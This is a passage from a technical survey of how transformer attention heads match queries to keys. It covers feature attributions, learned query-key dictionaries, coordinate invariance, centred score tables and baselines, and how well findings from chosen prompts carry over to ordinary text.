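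On multiple-choice questions, some heads attend to the right option partly because the query-side bias interacts with "correct answer" features in the keys. This interaction gives the heads a constant preference for correct answers, which other query features strengthen when the prompt calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues name the heads by their roles in these prompts but don't expect the heads to have only those roles on other text. HeadVis, a tool that the Transformer Circuits Thread published in 2026, applies feature attributions to heads on a broad range of text.

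The number of matches in a score depends on the choice of features. Each score compares one x with one y, so a dictionary that contained x and y themselves would attribute the whole score to one pair. Counting two matches for Mary Sue makes sense only because "Mary" and "name of an aunt" can also occur separately.

The imaginary fruit-and-animal head shows how much this choice can matter. Its fruit query is (3, 1), and its keys are (1, 1) for apple and (1, −1) for dog. One dictionary might have a noun feature, (1, 0), and a fruit-versus-animal feature, (0, 1). Another might have a fruit feature, (1, 1), and an animal feature, (1, −1), so the query would be two parts fruit and one part animal.

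| Dictionary | Fruit query on apple | Fruit query on dog |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and contrast | noun–noun 3, contrast–contrast 1 | noun–noun 3, contrast–contrast −1 |
| Fruit and animal | fruit–fruit 4 | animal–animal 2 |

The first dictionary describes the scores with a match that both categories share and a smaller one that separates them. The second uses a different pair of features for each category, with nothing shared. Both give the correct scores. Steering (strengthening or weakening a feature inside the model) wouldn't help us choose between them, because removing any vector from the query changes the scores by exactly the amount the formula predicts. We would need evidence from outside the head, such as which features the earlier layers write separately.

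*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same dependence in a real head that moves names in the task about John and Mary. With one set of features for the correct name, the repeated name and their positions, most interactions were close to zero. The exceptions were between features of the same kind, such as position with position. Other ways of computing the features gave patterns that were less sparse and harder to interpret.

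### One rule for colours and sums

Some of the evidence from Haiku doesn't depend on a dictionary. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Two groups of heads compare the colour word directly with "banana". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare that with the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

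In heads called concordance heads, "yellow" features in the query and "banana" features in the key raise the attention score, while "red" features in the query and "banana" features in the key lower it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties of things, and discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features leads to one of the two answers.

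To test this, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because a statement counts as wrong if it fails any one of several checks.

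The same concordance heads also check sums. For "18+5=23", the query at "23" contains features for numbers five apart, which match the "5". Replacing the 5 with a 6 makes the contribution negative. A list of feature pairs would need separate entries for bananas, sums and every other kind of fact, although the heads may be applying one general rule that checks whether two tokens fit together.

The weights support this reading. An eigenvector of M is a direction v for which Mv = λv. For a real eigenvalue λ, if both tokens contain v, their match along it contributes

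vᵀMv = λ|v|²

A positive λ therefore raises the score when the two tokens share v, and a negative λ lowers it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of M skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This skew doesn't depend on which features one chooses, but it explains the banana example only if the residual stream at "banana" already contains something like the direction for yellow. That is plausible, but the eigenvalues can't show it.

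Suppose M multiplied every vector in a 20-dimensional subspace by the same positive number. Any 20 perpendicular directions in that subspace would then give 20 matches of equal strength. The head would determine the subspace and its dimension, but the individual pairs would depend on which directions the researcher chose.

### Keys that compete

QK attribution explains the score for one key, but attention also depends on the scores of the other keys. Without position encoding, for instance, the terms a_i (f_iᵀMb) and bᵀMb cancel in the softmax, but they could still rank among the largest terms in the attribution. Subtracting each term's average over the other keys, as Franco and Crovella do for singular pairs, would remove them. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the terms for competing keys, but they have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

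In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of competition in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head and looked for pairs of input features that would activate each output feature. One output feature activates at the end of web addresses, where the query at "com" matches the key at "://". The coefficient for this pair is 0.079, but the coefficient for "com" with "twitter" is 0.097, so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". What the head copies from "twitter" doesn't activate the output feature. The attribution for "://" is the same whether or not "twitter" is present.

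By a rough criterion, most of the features they examined had a distractor like this. In a first-layer experiment, they also added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and the output feature weakened with each copy. Other features depend on counts. One tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times, so no single match explains its activity.

For most output features, about 100 rules of the form "this key feature, then this query feature", chosen from 10,000 candidate pairs, gave a good description. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules also ignore competition, and they worked less well in later layers. Friedman and colleagues say the features may be the wrong units, since they came from an autoencoder trained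 to reconstruct the residual stream. They suggest training an autoencoder on the queries and keys instead, or choosing input features that make the rules shorter.

### Learning pairs from attention patterns

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) had already tried to learn features for this purpose in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained one dictionary for queries and another for keys in three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern, so the dictionaries didn't have to capture differences among low scores that the softmax reduces to almost nothing. They then trained a mask to remove every feature pair that wasn't needed to reproduce the pattern, including pairs that have a high coefficient but never occur together in real text.

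Each dictionary had 2,400 features, which made 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of them per layer, and the reconstructed patterns were still accurate. Much of this reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that had stopped activating during training, but the mask also removed 80% to 90% of the pairs among the remaining features.

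The list is short partly because the sparsity penalties encouraged it to be. The small number of live features is better evidence about the model, because that number hardly changed with the size of the dictionary. However, Wynroe and Sharkey didn't use the standard technique for reviving dead features, and they found many of the remaining pairs hard to interpret.

One key feature, for names, interacted with several query features, including one active on prepositions and conjunctions and another active on titles that come before a name. These heads therefore seem to have a single key direction for names and several query features that lead them to attend to it. Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and directed several heads towards the first token of the text, the attention sink. Part of what looks like a constant preference for the sink may therefore come from a feature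 that is inactive on some tokens.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, tried a stricter version that they call QK diagonalization. Two encoders turn each query into activations p₁, p₂, … and each key into activations r₁, r₂, …, and the reconstructed score is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

This method pairs each query feature with exactly one key feature. If a head has one key feature for names and several query features that match it, the method has to store that key feature once for each match. Because the method always produces one-to-one pairs, finding them isn't evidence about the head.

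The researchers wanted a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less, with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, but they struggled to find a version that achieved this. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features, which help to continue repeated sequences, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error, and adding more features didn't lower the error further. When they trained on one head, the other features were mostly dead. When they trained on a whole layer, half of the other features raised the scores and half lowered the scores, with almost no net effect.

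Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of one-dimensional feature pairs can reproduce how heads form attention patterns, though a problem with their training setup could also explain their results. They have moved on to features with several dimensions on each side, which they compare with a dot product.

Induction itself suggests why one dimension may be too few. An induction head has to find an earlier token whose predecessor is the same as the current token. If z₁ to z_m are perpendicular directions that encode the identity of a token, x is the current token and y′ is the copy of the predecessor's identity stored at the earlier token, a simple match is

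(x·z₁)(y′·z₁) + … + (x·z_m)(y′·z_m)

This has rank m. A single m-dimensional feature can represent the whole rule, but one-dimensional features have to divide it into special cases. The features that Jermyn and colleagues found look like such cases, with one for surnames, one for syllables in words that start with C or K, and one for words about spatial directions. Their account of the failure is therefore plausible, though the experiment can't rule out a training problem.

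### Components that span several heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for pairs in the weights without fixing a list of features in advance. Each component of a query or key matrix reads one direction r from the residual stream and writes one direction w into query or key space. The unscaled score is then a sum over pairs of a query component c and a key component c′:

Σ_c Σ_c′ (x·r_c) (w_c · R(δ) w′_c′) (y·r′_c′)

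The vector w has a separate part for each head, so a component can act in several heads at once. Training optimizes the components so that only a few matter for any given token, and removing any combination of the others should not change the model's output much.

In the second attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model, the method found 15 active query components and 48 active key components, or 720 possible pairs for all six heads together. One query component mattered on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and produces much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing this query component greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other had no visible effect on it.

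The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words, mostly at longer distances. Almost all the attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one component that is nearly always active. This is close to the account with one shared direction, although the researchers were looking for many specialised parts. A larger model or a later layer could be different.

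There is some evidence that the components aren't just a product of the method's settings. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across an eight-fold range of capacity. By contrast, in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

But the reconstruction is imperfect. With only the components marked as important, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The researchers also used an optimiser to find which components marked as unimportant would do the most damage if removed. The KL divergence from the original output, a standard measure of difference, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to this attack would be undesirable, but the result after 160 steps shows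 that components marked as unimportant can still matter in combination.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that weights alone can be decomposed in many ways. They train a sparse autoencoder and the weight components together, and switch each component on only when its matching feature is active. To compare the two methods, they give a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and ask it to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

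| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

These results suggest that the earlier method doesn't work well in larger models. But none of the three tests used a query or key matrix, so they are only indirect evidence about attention scores. Tying components to features also makes the components depend on a dictionary again, because a different autoencoder would give different components.

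Cao and colleagues decomposed the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small. In one induction head, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names, and removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. But the pair can't be used to distinguish a token that follows "John" from one that follows "Mary", and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition didn't isolate the more specific signal. The head must use other components to pick out the right name, or a match in several dimensions like the one that Jermyn and colleagues propose.

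## How coordinates, centring and position encoding change the answer

Much of the evidence so far consists of cosines, variances and ranks computed from a head's queries and keys. But attention depends on these vectors only through their dot products, and very different sets of vectors can have the same dot products. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every query by A and every key by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse. Then

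(Aq)·(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = q·k

Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A and W_K by A⁻ᵀ leaves every score and the model's output unchanged, but it can greatly change the angles between queries. This describes the same head in different coordinates. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that if the model adds constant vectors to its queries and keys, those must be transformed in the same way.

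### One head in two sets of coordinates

The imaginary fruit-and-animal head has queries (3, 1) for fruit and (3, −1) for animals, and keys (1, 1) for apple, (1, −1) for dog and (−1, 0) for the comma. If we divide the first coordinate of each query by 3 and multiply the first coordinate of each key by 3, the queries become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the keys become (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). Every score stays the same. For example, the fruit query's score on apple was 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 and is now 1×3 + 1×1 = 4.

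| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two queries | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cosine between the apple and dog keys | 0 | 0.8 |
| Queries' squared length on the first axis | 90% | 50% |
| Fruit query's attention on apple | 88% | 88% |

The queries nearly share a direction in the original coordinates but are perpendicular in the new ones. Shrinking the first query axis to a thirtieth would lower their cosine to −0.98.

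Cosines between queries still depend on the choice of coordinates after the mean is subtracted. Suppose a head handles four categories, and its centred queries are (2, 1) for fruit, (2, −1) for vegetables, (−2, 1) for cars and (−2, −1) for buses. The cosine between fruit and vegetables is 0.6. Dividing the first coordinate of every query by four changes that cosine to −0.6, and multiplying the first coordinate of every key by four keeps every score the same.

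Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no angle or length based on a fixed inner product stays the same under all such changes. They conclude that these quantities describe a particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. One of their examples is KeyDiff, which deletes the keys most similar to the mean key. It could delete different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, though Yao, Li and Liu don't dispute that the method works.

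A rotation is a special case. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, describe two heads whose query and key weights differ only by a shared rotation. The heads have identical scores, although their weight matrices may look unrelated when compared entry by entry. Cordonnier and colleagues therefore compare the products of the query and key weights, which are the same for both heads. (They also state that the column spaces of the two heads' weights can be orthogonal. That is a mistake, because the rotation mixes the columns without changing the space they span.)

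Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied general invertible changes of coordinates to small image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same while the cosine between two internal vectors changed by 0.13 on average. One or two of each vector's ten nearest neighbours typically changed (the lists had an overlap of 0.72, measured as the items in both lists divided by the items in either). Cain chose how strongly to distort the coordinates, so these figures show that such changes are possible but don't measure how misleading cosines are in a real attention head.

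Yao and colleagues accept that the cosines computed from a trained model's weights are facts about that model, but they expect anyone who generalises from them to show that they recur across training runs. The coordinates also depend on the optimiser. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* shows that idealised gradient descent conserves the difference W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ, which limits how far the coordinates can drift during training. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, does not conserve it. In a small character-level model trained with AdamW, resetting each head to balanced coordinates every 200 steps left the overall loss unchanged, so the model's performance did not depend on the coordinates that AdamW had reached.

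### What narrows the choice

With rotary position encoding, A must commute with every rotation R(δ) to keep the scores unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that if the coordinate pairs all rotate at different speeds, A can only rotate each pair by some angle and stretch it by some factor. For a head of width d, this reduces A's free parameters from d² to d. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to compress, does not rotate the queries and keys because so few rotations are available there.

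The remaining freedom can still change cosines, because each rotary pair can have its own stretch factor. If the two axes of the fruit-and-animal head formed a single rotary pair, both would stretch equally and the query cosine would stay at 0.8. In a wider head, with the noun axis in one pair and the fruit axis in another, the cosine could still change from 0.8 to 0.

Many recent models also let several query heads share one set of keys. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the query heads in such a group must all use the same A. In Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads of width 128 and eight sets of keys in each layer, this reduces the free parameters per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The rotary restriction reduces them further, to 1,024. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that normalising the residual stream makes no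 difference, because it happens before the query and key weights act. Query heads that share keys also share coordinates, so their queries are easier to compare with one another than with those of heads that use other keys.

Some models, such as OLMo 2, normalise the queries and keys themselves. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the model divides each vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. The division rules out most stretching, since a stretch would change the sizes of different queries by different factors. Rotations are still allowed, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves for a single overall gain, but they don't change cosines. The choice of coordinates therefore affects cosines measured after the gains but not those measured just before them. For example, doubling the query gains for a rotary pair and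 halving the matching key gains can change the cosines after the gains without changing any score.

### A table built from scores

Since the scores don't depend on coordinates, neither does anything computed from them alone. Let T_cd be the average score of queries that ask for class c on keys of class d, leaving out the scaling and, for now, position encoding. The average over all pairs equals the dot product of the two class means, q̄_c·k̄_d. Now subtract the mean of each row and the mean of each column, and add back the overall mean:

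T̃_cd = T_cd − (mean of row c) − (mean of column d) + (overall mean)

= q̄_c·k̄_d − q̄_c·k̄ − q̄·k̄_d + q̄·k̄

= (q̄_c − q̄)·(k̄_d − k̄)

Here q̄ and k̄ are the averages of the class means. The centred table therefore equals the dot products of the centred queries and keys, and can be computed from the scores alone.

The row means are the terms that contain the mean key, and they cancel in the softmax. The column means contain the head's fixed preferences among keys, so they belong in a separate row next to the centred table.

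In the fruit-and-animal head, the fruit query scores 4, 2 and −3 on apple, dog and the comma, and the animal query scores 2, 4 and −3. Both row means are 1, the column means are 3, 3 and −3, and the overall mean is 1. The centred entry for fruit on apple is 4 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 1, and the full centred table has rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The fixed preferences, which are the column means minus the overall mean, are 2, 2 and −4. These numbers are the same in both sets of coordinates.

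The table can distinguish several of the possibilities that cosines confuse:

- If the centred table is close to zero and the column means differ, all the queries rank the classes in the same way.
- If C classes are equally distinct and each has its own direction, the centred table has rank C − 1 and equal singular values.
- If the classes share a smaller space, the rank is lower. Sixteen categories spaced around a circle would give rank 2, compared with 15 for sixteen perpendicular directions.

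A large set of fixed preferences can occur with any of these patterns, but in the first pattern they account for all of the selection.

The cosine between two queries' rows can also replace the cosine between the queries themselves. After subtracting only the row means, the fruit and animal rows are (3, 1, −4) and (1, 3, −4), with a cosine of 0.85. This is high mainly because both queries have higher scores with the nouns than with the comma. Without the comma, the centred rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is −1. The result no longer depends on the coordinates, but it still depends on which keys are included, so a study has to state them.

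For individual keys, Yao and colleagues propose a distance based on the same idea:

distance² = average over queries of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)²

This is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces another. It is 4 for apple and dog, and 37 for apple and the comma. In the new coordinates, it equals the ordinary squared distance between the keys, because the queries there have the same average squared size in every direction.

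### From prompts to an intervention

A full measurement could go as follows:

1. Choose the classes and write many prompts for each, with different items but the same layout. Save the queries at the token that makes the request. Take the keys from other prompts, so that a query cannot reflect the particular items in the comparison.
2. Split the prompts and items in each class into two random halves.
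3. In each half, average the queries and keys by class and compute the table T. With rotary encoding, use one fixed offset for the whole table.
4. Centre both tables and keep the column means.
5. Find the singular value decomposition of the first half's table. For r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, keep only the r strongest components and measure the squared difference from the second half's table. The r with the smallest error is the estimated rank.
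6. Shuffle the class labels of the queries and repeat the calculation many times. The real table should be larger than the shuffled ones and predict the held-out half better.
7. Change the queries along the directions found, and check that attention moves as predicted on new prompts.

Step 5 needs held-out items because noise gives almost any table the highest possible rank, but the noise in one half of the items doesn't help predict the other half. Shuffled labels are a better baseline than random directions because directions that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates can bunch together in another. Shuffling the labels gives the same result in every set of coordinates.

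For step 7, each component of the table has a strength σ, a list a with one number per query class and a list b with one number per key class. Combine the centred class means into

z = Σ_c a_c (q̄_c − q̄)

Then z·(k̄_d − k̄) = σ b_d for every key class d, so adding z to a query changes its average score on each class by σ b_d, apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax. In the fruit-and-animal head, z is (0, √2), which lies on the fruit axis. The average change in score follows from the algebra, so the experiment tests whether the head's attention on individual prompts and the model's answer change accordingly. A fair control would use a different direction, scaled to change the scores by the same total amount rather than to match the length of z, because length depends on coordinates.

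The table averages over each class, so it cannot show how a head distinguishes one fruit from another, although a table with one column per item could. It also cannot reveal classes that the researcher didn't think to include.

### What the other measures can show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show | Depends on the head's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | A long shared component | Which keys a query favours | Yes |
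| Centred cosine | Which classes differ from the mean in similar ways | Whether any key responds to the difference | Yes |
| Principal component plot | The directions of greatest spread | Small differences that decide between keys | Yes |
| Principal angles | Whether two subspaces overlap | How strongly the head uses the overlap | Only in query-key space |
| Projection kernel of weights | How much two heads' subspaces overlap | How one head treats different inputs | No |
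| Representational similarity | Whether queries and keys arrange the classes alike | Whether matching queries and keys align | Usually |
| Centred kernel alignment | The same, as a single number | Which classes agree | Yes, except for rotations and uniform scaling |
| Stable rank | Whether one direction dominates | How many weaker directions matter | Yes |
| Centred score table | How queries for each class rank the key classes | Differences within a class | No |

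Stable rank is easy to misread when the mean query vector is long. In the fruit-and-animal head, the stable rank is 1.1 in the original coordinates, which suggests a single direction, but 2 in the new coordinates. The centred score table has rank 1 in both coordinate systems.

Representational similarity analysis compares a table of the similarities among the class queries with a matching table for the class keys. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a standard way to reduce such a comparison to one number between 0 and 1. Neither method tests whether a query matches its own key. If the queries for 16 categories lie around a circle and their keys lie around the same circle turned by 90°, both methods show perfect agreement, although each query scores zero with its own category's key. Canonical correlation analysis, a related method, is unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates, unlike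 the other two. But it cannot separate good matches from bad ones when there are at least as many dimensions as items, so with 13 class means in a 128-dimensional head it would usually show a perfect match.

Principal angles compare whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines of these angles:

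projection kernel = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m

If two subspaces share some orthogonal axes and are otherwise perpendicular, this measure equals the number of shared axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues apply it to the subspaces of the residual stream that heads read from and write to. A does not affect the result, because it mixes the rows of W_Q without changing the space they span.

In GPT-2 small, the kernel linked the inhibition heads to the name-mover heads more clearly than did an older score based on the size of the weights. The two measures ranked pairs of heads similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but not among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, where the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Kernel values must be compared with a baseline, for which Yamagiwa and colleagues use random subspaces. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions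 have an expected kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3, so a value of 5 out of 64 would not indicate a special relationship.

Centring can also change conclusions about how much heads differ. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compares heads by their query-key matrices and measures the effective rank of the set. When all heads share one set of keys, their matrices have a large common part, which lowers the uncentred rank. The centred rank stays high because the heads still have specialised queries.

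Several of the earlier results don't depend on the head's coordinates. Moving a whole query between prompts has the same effect on attention in any coordinates, and the singular vectors of the query-key matrix lie in the residual stream, so changing the head's coordinates doesn't affect them. The contrastive covariance ΔC that Lee and colleagues use does partly depend on the coordinates. Changing them turns ΔC into A ΔC A⁻¹, which has the same exact rank but different singular values, so the ranks they estimated at the 99% threshold could change. Similarly, the average score q̄·k in Q-Filters is the same in all coordinates, but the strongest singular direction of the queries is not.

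### Before or after the rotation

With rotary position encoding, queries can be compared before or after the rotation. The rotation does not change the cosine between two queries at the same position, because it turns both by the same amount. At different positions, even identical queries point in different directions after the rotation. Measuring after the rotation therefore mixes content with position, which makes a shared component look weaker.

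Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured the rotation's effect on keys in five Pythia models with sequences of 128 tokens. The rotation roughly halved the share of the keys' spread that lay along their strongest direction, but reduced the share along the strongest eight only slightly. The lengths of the keys did not change. The effect grows with the length of the text. Wertheimer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if all the keys lie on one line through the origin, the rotation eventually raises their stable rank by a factor between 2 and the head width. The factor is 2 when the line lies in a single rotary pair, because the rotation then spreads the keys around a circle.

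Measuring before the rotation isolates the content, but the head's actual scores come from q·R(δ)k. A query and a key that point the same way in a rotary pair contribute nothing from that pair when the offset turns it by 90°, and lower the score when it turns by 180°. The score table should therefore use

T_cd(δ) = q̄_c·R(δ)k̄_d

with a separate table for each of several offsets. If the rank or the pattern changes with δ, the head's preference between categories depends on distance. Averaging over all offsets first would hide this, and would also remove most of what the fast-rotating pairs contribute.

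Every query-key comparison should state at what stage of the computation it was made and which tokens it included. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026), for example, computes cosines after both normalisation and rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. It uses the last 256 queries of an 8,192-token text and 7,935 earlier keys. It excludes the first key, the attention sink, and plots it separately.

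### How much alignment to expect by chance

A large cosine or a low rank means little without a baseline. Balasubramanian measured what share of the spread of a head's keys around their mean lies in the eight strongest directions. For GPT-2 small the average was 77%. Random Gaussian keys would give 29% with 128 tokens and 64 dimensions, and 16% with 256 dimensions, so the same percentage can mean different things in different models. A second baseline, which the paper describes as shuffling token positions, gave 51% for GPT-2 small and 82% for Pythia-160M, where the real figure was 89%. This baseline is hard to interpret because reordering a set of keys cannot change how their spread divides among directions, so the shuffle must have altered something else.

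Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, provide the most thorough tests of an alignment measure, though they study what heads copy rather than their queries and keys. They first measured the cosine between a head's output at a token and that token's own value vector, the vector the head would copy from it. As a null model, they replaced this value vector with one from a random earlier position in the same text. Across 5,408 heads in nine models, the cosine under the null model was 48% to 63% of the original. In Pythia-6.9B, it was 0.198, compared with 0.340 originally.

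The baseline depended heavily on text length. In GPT-2, the token-specific part of the alignment rose from 24% of the total at 64 tokens to 41% at 1,024. Background similarity among queries could easily vary with length too, so a comparison between categories should use prompts of equal length.

They also checked repeatability by splitting the documents in half and correlating the results across heads. The cosines were almost perfectly repeatable, with correlations above 0.99. The effect of removing the aligned component from a head was much less repeatable, with correlations of 0.80 in GPT-2 and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. A large cosine did not reliably predict a large effect. The correlation between the two was 0.46 in GPT-2 but about zero in Pythia-410M. A repeatable cosine can therefore be a poor predictor of what a head does, though a weak correlation may also reflect noise in the measured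 effect.

In their last check, Basavaraj and Kumar trained small models that could learn to remove the aligned component and compared them with models that could remove an arbitrary direction. Over eight seeds, removing the token's own value direction lowered the loss by 0.0029, while removing the arbitrary direction had no detectable effect. They acknowledge that this control was imperfect because the arbitrary direction was fixed, while the value direction changed from token to token. Similarly, when an intervention changes queries differently from prompt to prompt, its control should also vary by prompt.

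### Comparing training runs

Balasubramanian trained copies of a 12-layer Pythia model from different random seeds. At every depth, the share of spread in the eight strongest directions differed by at most 0.016 between two copies with different initial weights. But the copies' dominant subspaces were far apart, with average angles well above zero and towards 90°.

The agreement in spread is the kind of evidence Yao and colleagues ask for. The measure depends on coordinates, but training seems to reach coordinates that give similar values. However, this evidence comes from a single small architecture, and a similar amount of concentration doesn't mean that the same categories have similar queries.

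The disagreement in direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because nothing aligns the coordinates of two runs with different initial weights. Their subspaces could be far apart even if both models computed the same function. For two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 1/8, so the angle expected by chance is about 69° rather than 90°. The subspaces also separated when only the order of the training data changed. That result is more informative because those runs started from the same weights, but their coordinates could still have drifted apart during training.

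Score tables avoid this problem, because the entry for fruit queries on animal keys has the same meaning in every run. A researcher could give two models the same prompts, compute a centred table for each head and correlate the tables. Heads have no fixed order across runs, so the researcher would first have to match each head in one model to its closest counterpart in the other. Choosing the best of several hundred candidates will produce some agreement by chance, so the researcher should match heads on one half of the items and compare them on the other half.

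## Whether findings from chosen prompts hold on ordinary text

Even a measurement that doesn't depend on a head's coordinates describes only the queries and keys it was computed from. Most of the results so far come from prompts that researchers wrote to bring out one behaviour, such as prompts involving lists, boxes or name puzzles. On ordinary text, the same head may use other directions, or use the same directions for a broader purpose.

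Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They studied heads that attend to the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. They split each query and key into a mean and a remainder (q′ and k′), and found that only the q′·k′ term contained much information about which letter was right. When they kept only the three strongest directions of the remainders, the heads worked as well as before. With four options, one would expect about three directions, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension.

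When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys mostly still pointed the same way, but they were closer to their means. The directions therefore seem to encode partly an option's place in the list and partly the familiar letters.

A low-dimensional summary can fail on other inputs because it keeps the directions that vary most on the chosen prompts. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match nested brackets, then reduced the second layer's queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. The reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, but its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original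 handled almost perfectly.

The choice of prompts also affects which heads researchers study. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares ways of picking the top 100 visual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The lists picked from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common, but lists picked using different types of question had a median of only 55 in common.

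Some findings from chosen prompts also hold on ordinary text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies four induction heads in the model OLMoE using synthetic text. Removing these heads also damaged induction on ordinary web text, where it changed the logit of the repeated token 13.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

### Starting from ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a model over a large dataset instead of chosen prompts. It shows where a given head attends most strongly, which tokens it attends from and to most, and how its queries, keys and outputs spread out along their main directions. The public code, Anthropic's *headvis*, can do this with the model alone. To split an attention score into feature pairs, as Kamath and colleagues did, it also needs a trained feature dictionary.

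Luger and colleagues studied several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three of them differ in whether inputs share a direction. They chose these heads by hand, so we can't infer how common each result is. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so other researchers can now look for similar heads in open models.

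### Years, split words and newlines

One of the three heads came from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. By the third line, Haiku could predict the breaks reliably at every width.

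The character counts lie along a curve in the residual stream, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in their average vectors. Each count has its own direction, but certain heads rotate the curve so that every count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A query from near the end of a line then matches the key of the previous newline.

Other heads help measure line width by attending from each newline to the previous one. On a wider range of text, Gurnee and colleagues saw some of these heads attend instead to "@@", a string that marks locations in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into a line-breaking prompt, it drew some of the attention and Haiku no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, so the failure was fairly specific, and they would have been unlikely to find it by studying line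 breaks alone.

Luger and colleagues examined one of the line-width heads in HeadVis and found two further behaviours. The head often attends from the second part of a long word to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second token to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in "1776". Together with the head's behaviour on newlines, these accounted for most of the examples they saw.

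They then collected the token pairs for which the head had the largest output and plotted the main directions of its queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot. This suggests that each behaviour has its own query and key directions, but doesn't prove it. The queries at a newline and at "776" would probably differ anyway, because the tokens differ, and the difference could lie along directions in which the keys have no component. Luger and colleagues therefore use such plots only to suggest hypotheses.

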